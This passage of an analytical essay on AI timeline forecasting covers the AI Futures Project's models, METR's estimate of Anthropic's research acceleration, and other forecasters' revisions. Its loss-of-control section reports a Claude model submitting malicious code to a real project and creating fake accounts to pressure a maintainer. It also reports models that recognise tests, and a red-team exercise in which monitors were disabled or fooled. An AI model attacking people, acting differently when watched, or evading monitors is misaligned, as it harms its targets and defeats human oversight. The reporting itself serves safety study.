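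Training and benchmarks favour work that software can check. A laboratory experiment may take days and use up materials, and if it fails, it may be unclear which step went wrong. An index like AECI can therefore rise twice as fast while abilities that software can't easily check improve much more slowly.

How much sooner a dangerous capability arrives depends on how much of the general speedup applies to it. If general progress doubles in speed but only half of the gain applies to a particular dangerous capability, progress toward that capability is 1.5 times as fast, and it arrives in 16 months instead of 24.

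| Share of the extra pace that carries over | General pace 1.4× | General pace 2× |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 months | 12 months |
| Half | 20 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 22 months | 19 months |
| None | 24 months | 24 months |

Nobody has measured these shares. Hacking probably belongs near the top of the table, and the hands-on parts of biology much lower. Automated research covers a wide range, from speeding up programs to choosing research questions.

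The shares could also grow, because faster AI research would let companies try more ways of training models on work that is hard to check. Success there would speed up progress on the dangerous capabilities that had lagged behind. Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated soon should therefore be wary of assuming that biology will stay near the bottom for long, even though the laboratory work would still take time.

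### Loss of control

Hacking and weapons are dangerous mainly because someone might misuse a model, but loss of control could happen without misuse. The fear is that a model will pursue something its developers didn't intend, and that people won't notice or won't be able to stop it. Anthropic's threshold for this danger covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

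Coding agents bring this danger closer even when their abilities stay the same, because staff give them more access as they delegate more work. By August, OpenAI's agents were working about three times as many hours as its research staff. A forecast based only on benchmark scores would miss this growth in delegation and access.

The 2026 incidents are evidence about the models' behaviour as well as their skill. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute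 replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said they were being tested, so they might behave differently outside a test.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. Faster progress shortens the time for which that reason holds. If limited capability would have kept the risk low for another two years at the old pace, it will keep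 it low for only one year at double that pace.

Safety would then depend more on monitoring. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, but that conclusion depends on models continuing to write out their plans where a monitor can read them.

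Outside checks also become less useful as AI development speeds up. METR needed about 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's data on the acceleration of its research. At double the old pace, the company's models would advance as much in those 11 weeks as they previously did in 22, so the newest models may differ considerably from the ones an evaluator set out to assess.

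## How the AI Futures Project turns coding evidence into dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most explicit calculation of dates from evidence about coding agents. The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which an AI company automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks) by the end of 2027. The group later decided that this would probably take years longer, but since November 2026 it has expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

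### The group's milestones

An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. An AI can write most of a company's code without meeting that standard. Claude already writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the company still needs engineers to specify the work, check it and do whatever Claude can't.

A company with an Automated Coder would still need people to choose experiments and interpret the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher also does that work, well enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

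Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the group's name for AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. TED-AI would be as good as the best human hackers and could do the planning for a biological weapon, whereas an Automated Coder might be dangerous only at tasks close to programming.

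### How the model works

The AI Futures Model, which the group released at the end of 2025, simulates a leading AI company. As the company's effective compute grows, its AI gets better at coding and at research taste. This adds to the company's research effort, although the supply of chips for experiments limits how much. The research improves the algorithms, which increases effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

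Once AI has automated coding, research taste largely determines how long the company takes to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher. Forecasters choose their own ranges of values for this and other uncertain quantities. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, expects AI's research taste to improve about 30% faster than Eli Lifland expects. Data support only some of these values, and the rest are guesses. The model runs many simulations with values drawn from each forecaster's ranges, and the spread of results gives a probability for each date.

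The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the model's results. In August 2026 Lifland chose later dates than the model gave, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

Nobody can directly measure how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates a quantity it can observe and guesses what value that quantity will have when the Automated Coder arrives.

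The AI Futures Project began with METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. It is unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Forecasters also disagree about how much easier each doubling is than the last, and their assumptions about this can change the dates a great deal.

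In August the group added revenue as an anchor. It fits a curve relating the Epoch Capabilities Index to the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. The group assumes that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, doubling the required revenue delays the date by less than five months, so an error in the guess matters fairly little. A bigger problem is that revenue also depends on how many chips a company sets aside for customers and how much profit it makes on them. Anthropic's growth of 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to just under fivefold a year, may reflect a shortage of chips rather than slower progress in its models.

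The group gives the most weight to the remaining anchor, coding uplift. It thinks the amount of uplift an Automated Coder would provide is clearer than its time horizon or its developer's revenue would be. It also expects uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons as effective compute increases, though uplift is harder to measure.

All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people guessed the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but the group acknowledges they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from a simple uplift model before choosing its inputs.

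### A worked example with coding uplift

The simple model needs only three numbers. *U* is the present coding uplift, *T* is the uplift from an Automated Coder, and *d* is the number of months in which the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles:

months until an Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*T* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 from the uplift because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June 2027, 9 in November 2027, 17 in April 2028 and 20 in May 2028.

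| Present coding uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Time to an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are 35 months apart. Differences in the present uplift account for 31 of those months, and differences in the doubling time account for the other 4. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds only three and a half months.

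The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, which asked about total output rather than coding alone. If staff judged their output correctly, their coding uplift was probably higher. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the uplift of 4 falls to about 2.7. The Automated Coder would then be about 18 months away at the five-month doubling time.

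Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It comes from the new recruits in METR's follow-up trial, and METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Even if 1.04 is right, 44 months is too long. METR collected the data in late 2025, so the growth should start then, which moves the date from spring 2030 to about mid-2029.

The group estimated the doubling time by comparing two of Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later, so the gain doubled roughly every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the group lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. The surveys are hard to compare because the 1.25 is a median from people chosen from the 30 heaviest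 Claude Code users, while the 4 is the other survey's average.

The group argues that exaggeration by staff affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. This is true if staff always overstate the *gain* by the same proportion. But if they overstate their total speed by a factor of 1.5, the reported 1.25 would mean that AI was slowing them down (1.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.83), and there would have been no gain to double.

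### How the dates lengthened in 2025

When the group published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its medians were somewhat later. AI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier, so the median is later than the most likely year. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028.

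A critic who writes as titotal examined the code behind those dates and advised people to prefer plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project first replied that the critique would not change its median significantly, then conceded that it might. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* said that the group had never asked people to trust the model completely, and that intuition combined with a model was better than intuition alone.

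The new December 2025 model moved the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later. Most of the change came from the modelling rather than new evidence about AI. In particular, the group now thought AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

### Grading *AI 2027*

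The group also used the scenario to forecast without the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the rise would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, the group estimated that it would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

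The results varied widely between predictions:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Time horizons had grown slightly faster than a corrected version of the scenario's curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The estimated boost to research from AI was below the scenario's, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate for early 2025.

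The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group also grades its own predictions, though it has published them and their outcomes in a spreadsheet.

By August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implies an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would imply early 2028. Both dates are earlier than May 2028, the date from the uplift calculation, but the differences are small given how uncertain that calculation is.

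### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April the group moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for a TED-AI moved by about the same amount.

The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought METR's time horizon was growing faster, because METR's revised task suite showed faster growth and the newest models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

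If the best model's 80% time horizon was two hours in April and a working year is 2,000 hours, a simple extrapolation puts an Automated Coder 64 months away with Kokotajlo's old inputs and 40 months away with the new ones. The faster doubling accounts for 17 of the 24 months' difference, and the lower requirement for the other 7. Kokotajlo's actual dates were earlier because the full model also lets AI speed up its own development and allows for later doublings to be easier. The faster doubling was based on measurements, but the lower requirement was based on one forecaster's impression of one model.

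The group also cited Claude Code's sales and continued predictions by AI company researchers that automated research would come soon. It gave those predictions little weight because many other researchers expected automated research to take longer.

The August update changed the methods more than the dates, which became only slightly earlier. The new anchors broadly agreed with the old one. Early results from P-Zero Research, which later published *TasteVal*, led Lifland to expect research taste to improve faster. But the group had also started to account for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms help, which made a very rapid rise to superintelligence less likely. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

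### The November forecast

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which gives almost the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

This 1.7 refers to overall AI progress, which is much harder to speed up than researchers' work. To reach it, researchers would have to be about 5.8 times as productive in the earlier example with equal weights, or 3.7 times as productive with Greenblatt's weights.

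The group then used its model to reproduce *AI 2027* and found that the scenario reached the same speed-up in about April 2027, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If METR was right, reality was therefore five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August the group had judged AI's contribution to research to be one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. Agents can hardly have improved enough in three months to explain the reversal, so either the group had been underestimating their contribution or METR's figure is too high.

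The November update reports that all its authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028.

### Why the model gave the speed-up less than 4%

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. The earlier example of a researcher who used to spend half the week coding helps to explain why. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, coding uplift would have grown from 2 to about 2.5 by November, making research labour 1.43 times as productive and overall progress only 1.10 times as fast. Reaching 1.7 would require either a far higher coding uplift or a lot of help with the rest of the job. The full model is more complicated, but it started from the same low estimate of uplift.

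The group looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. One possible fault is that in December 2025 the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before automating coding. That change had pushed the dates back by years, and METR's finding is evidence against the lower estimate.

When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and someone reports that it has happened, the report may be wrong rather than the model. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving the 1.7 a 4% chance, and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to publish these findings if the 1.7 were true as if it were false. The forecaster should then raise the probability to about 29%. A forecaster who started at 15%, to allow for faults in the model, should raise it to 64%. METR's assessment can thus justify a large change of mind and still leave a lot of doubt about the 1.7.

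### The methods behind the new dates

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
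| Staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from discarding every simulation inconsistent with METR's finding. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August simulations had reached a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. AI tended to improve unusually quickly in those that did, so they also show very fast progress afterwards. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later, because the speed-up grew less steeply in the remaining simulations. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

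The research taste method makes fewer assumptions. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace until AI's judgement equals that of the top human researchers. Unlike the July figure, the September figure includes the uncertainty in the inputs.

This method assumes that the faster pace will continue, whether or not AI caused it. The exact pace isn't critical. If the July 2027 date is based on progress staying 1.9 times as fast as before, then the remaining distance in November was about 15 months at the old pace. At 1.4 times the old pace, AI would cover it by October 2027, and at 1.1 times by January 2028. An error in the distance could matter far more, because models are already good at designing experiments but, as Hall and Myers found, much weaker at coming up with research questions. If choosing questions takes AI twice as long to master as the group assumes, the date moves from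 July 2027 to March 2028.

The other extrapolations depend on how Anthropic and its staff describe their own work. The recent jump in the share of work that Claude leads may exaggerate how much its role has grown. Staff may overestimate their uplift, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. But the group points out that the calculation leaves out any further acceleration from automation, an omission that would make the date too late.

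Tom Davidson's simple model also points to 2027. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips, which Davidson considers uncertain.

### How much depends on METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project calls METR's assessment the biggest single influence on its new forecast. 凤凰网 reports that the project acknowledges having much less public evidence for AI's 80% share, and for the 1.7 that follows from it, than for the 1.9-fold increase in pace. The February date is the weakest because it needs all of these figures to be right. The research taste date depends mostly on the 1.9, but METR's other analyses of the same scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

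The methods also share much of their evidence. The simulations and the research taste method both rely on METR's findings about Anthropic, and two others use Anthropic's surveys or its ratings of its own work. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks or staff give too favourable a picture, several of the dates are too early. Most of the dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used data from different companies.

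In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) returns to the objection about computing power for experiments, and now expects growth in that computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Even if agents were responsible for all the rest of the 1.9-fold pace, they alone would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. That would still be surprising under the August model, but less so than 1.7 was.

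Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers anywhere near seven times as fast, as one version of the calculation requires. If it did, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The 98% figure is based on the assumption that a team needs 49 times as many members to work seven times as fast, because people working in parallel duplicate effort.

On the same assumption, OpenAI's survey of its researchers implies an uplift of only about 1.3. But OpenAI asked them what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, so the result excludes any help they already got from GPT-5.2. The survey also comes from a different company. It is good evidence against a sevenfold uplift at OpenAI, but it can't rule out the threefold or fourfold uplift that the group's 1.7 requires with Greenblatt's weights.

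Tadepalli also objects that if better internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, Google should have fallen further behind. Instead, its publicly released Gemini 4 models have caught up with the leaders, even though its internal models were apparently weaker. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a larger lead in unreleased models.

### From AI research to other expert work

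The forecast for a TED-AI also requires assuming that AI able to do AI research will soon master almost everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR did not examine this step. Progress in other fields may depend on data that an AI company can't generate on its own computers, such as the results of laboratory experiments or records of how experts handle unusual cases. The group's model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

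A TED-AI could also do AI research, so a forecaster must consider a Superhuman AI Researcher at least as likely by the same date. Someone who gives a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of a TED-AI by then is assuming that, if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in time, there is about a 71% chance that a TED-AI does too. That leaves only months for AI to advance from one field to nearly all expert work. The 2027 date is therefore better supported for automated research than for a TED-AI, and this difference matters most for dangers that involve skills far from coding.

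### The condition that nobody slows down

Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group implied in its documents that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between the earlier and later dates could therefore come from a change in what the forecasters were estimating.

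In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel of professional forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that governments or companies would deliberately delay a TED-AI by at least a year. Some panelists thought existing safety measures might already have caused a month's delay. Oscar estimates that including the panel's forecast makes the AI Futures Project's median dates for a TED-AI seven to nine months later. This estimate assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however soon a TED-AI would otherwise arrive, although a later date would give governments more time to act.

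The AI Futures Project is calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it believes companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. Its forecast assumes no such pause, so if companies do pause and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, that will not show the forecast was wrong.

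## How other forecasters changed their estimates, and who did not

In 2025 other forecasters also moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research began 2025 with a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt cut this to 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt's estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

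Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might give models a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, agents would need another four years to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Automating the rest of research engineering would probably take more than a year after that.

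At that rate, the best model's 50% time horizon would have been about six hours in April 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

Wiblin recounts that Andrej Karpathy thought in October 2025 that agents needed another decade, but by December was calling them a "powerful alien tool". His December remarks were about how useful agents had already become and did not include a new date for automated research or any other later milestone.

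### Agents that beat expectations

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

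In March Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since Mythos Preview, they passed 40 hours around the end of August and will be near 90 hours at the end of December. So her January range was probably too low, and her March guess looks reasonable.

Cotra also suggested that time horizons might soon stop limiting what agents can do. A month-long project is easier to divide between several people than an hour spent finding one bug, where each step depends on the last. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage larger projects by splitting the work among others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

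By early April, Greenblatt had raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That was slightly above the original estimate of 25%, even though 15 fewer months remained. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that several models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations and that Greenblatt expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026.

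Greenblatt had also tested agents on very large jobs. On two software projects that might take a person 3 to 30 years, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They could write their own tests and keep correcting the code until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, they made between a few days and just over a week of progress.

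Greenblatt concluded that agents' judgement was improving much more slowly than their other abilities, and that AI seemed at least several years away from using expensive experiments more efficiently than top human experts. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 matched experts' scores in P-Zero Research's tests with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments. People had chosen the problems, but the result suggests that Greenblatt was still too cautious about part of research taste.

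Greenblatt forecast that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Under Greenblatt's own weights, that implies a research labour uplift of about 1.4 to 2, whereas METR's later estimate implies about 4.2.

Another of Greenblatt's forecasts has held up better. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that by early 2027 agents would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an AI company's engineers a full day. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Agents' ability to work alone therefore doesn't seem to be far ahead of this forecast, even if METR is right that they have sped up research much more than Greenblatt expected.

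### Wiblin's review in July

In January, Rob Wiblin would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible for 2029 or 2030. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible for 2028, so his estimates had moved about one year earlier.

Wiblin gave five reasons, including that useful agents had arrived about a year early, AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. Mythos Preview had also put the best models about three months ahead of schedule, which Wiblin attributed mainly to the model's size.

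The remaining reason was cost. In January, Wiblin had worried that models were improving largely by using more computation on each question, which might eventually make them more expensive than people. A Redwood Research analysis then found that successful AI work on METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as human work, even as the tasks got longer.

Some of the review is already out of date. Wiblin thought progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, but METR's later data on Anthropic's unreleased models makes that less likely. Wiblin was also slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but within months it had.

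### Dwarkesh Patel and the lesson from mathematics

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

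Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that trains better models, even if nobody fully understands why it works. AI can look for one by persistently combining ideas from different fields. For example, Patel says people could have assembled the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from existing ideas two years earlier than they did.

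The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. This is a good reply if AI research mainly needs better answers to known questions. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while finding out whether a training method works in a large model can take a great many chips. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can find good ideas, but much weaker evidence that it could test them quickly.

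Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that the hard part of AI research is defining what to measure, and then finding data and tasks that improve it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that researchers already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel also describes a study that found that better data explained more of the improvement in models' initial training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the gains from better data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That answers the objection for initial training, but models may still need data from specialists to master medicine or law.

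### Which reasons shortened the estimates

The table sorts these revisions by the three ways coding agents can shorten an estimate: by being better than the forecaster expected, by speeding up research, and by bringing in money.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | All AI research automated by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | Agents worse than expected |
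| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours | Agents better than expected |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | All AI research automated by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% | Mainly agents better than expected, partly faster research |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | All AI research automated | Plausible in 2029–2030 | Plausible in 2028 | All three |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Most of a decade away or more | By 2030 | Mainly AI better than expected, partly faster research |

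Until November, when forecasters changed their estimates, the main reason was usually that AI had turned out better than they expected. Coding agents were only part of this. Patel relied heavily on mathematics, and two of Wiblin's five reasons were the size of Mythos Preview and the cost of running models.

### Compounding acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave forecasters a new reason to think that AI was making dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The next day, Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

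Such an extrapolation depends heavily on whether the pace of progress keeps increasing. Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again after every further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total is always less than 12 months, however many years' worth of progress are needed. If each doubling of the pace takes two years' worth of progress instead, the limit is 24 months. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. METR's estimate of the current pace doesn't settle which of these assumptions is closest to the truth.

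Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. By November, he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two estimates are for different milestones, so it is unclear how much his timeline shortened.

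Zvi Mowshowitz changed his estimates little, because staff at AI companies had been warning of short timelines for some time. He thinks anyone surprised by METR's findings had given those warnings too little weight. But outsiders had good reason to discount them, since the staff couldn't share most of their evidence and some had overestimated their own productivity.

### Davidson's three-stage feedback loop

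Tom Davidson distinguishes the date when AI fully automates AI research from what happens afterwards. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on the strength of his three-stage loop, in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to research effort, and the effort produces better models.

The strength of the loop is roughly the product of the strengths of its stages. Suppose algorithms that are 1% more efficient supply 3% more research labour, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort, and 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. A 1% improvement then leads to another of 1.5% (3 × 0.5 × 1), and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips cuts the 0.5% to 0.2%, the next improvement is only 0.6%, and the gains fade. These figures are illustrative, but they show that AI can supply a great deal of research labour without causing an explosion.

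METR judged that Anthropic's models had improved by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Davidson had not expected that much improvement to supply so much extra labour. The findings are weaker evidence about whether a shortage of chips would stop extra labour from adding to research effort. In the first version of the essay, on 12 November, Davidson wrote that they ruled out the strongest views about computing bottlenecks, but six days later wrote only that they counted against those views. Davidson also came to think that research effort produces slightly more progress than expected, because some of the recent speed-up seemed to have come from AI progress becoming easier.

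Together, these changes moved Davidson strongly towards an earlier date for automated research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. METR's findings are direct evidence about the date, which depends on how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving while companies keep adding chips. An explosion depends on whether the loop of AI improving AI would keep accelerating without more chips, and nobody has observed that happening. Davidson estimates that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and doubts that society could cope with that.

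### Panels of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel expects much slower change than the forecasters above do, and progress has already exceeded several of its predictions.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did this about a year after the forecast.

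*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved 3, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked.

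The panel's overall view has changed little. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

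The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, so the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Respondents were also predicting when most panelists would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

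A company could automate its research well before a product met that definition, so 2050 isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027. But the definition can hardly explain the whole 23-year gap, so the panel must also expect automated research to arrive later or to have much smaller effects.

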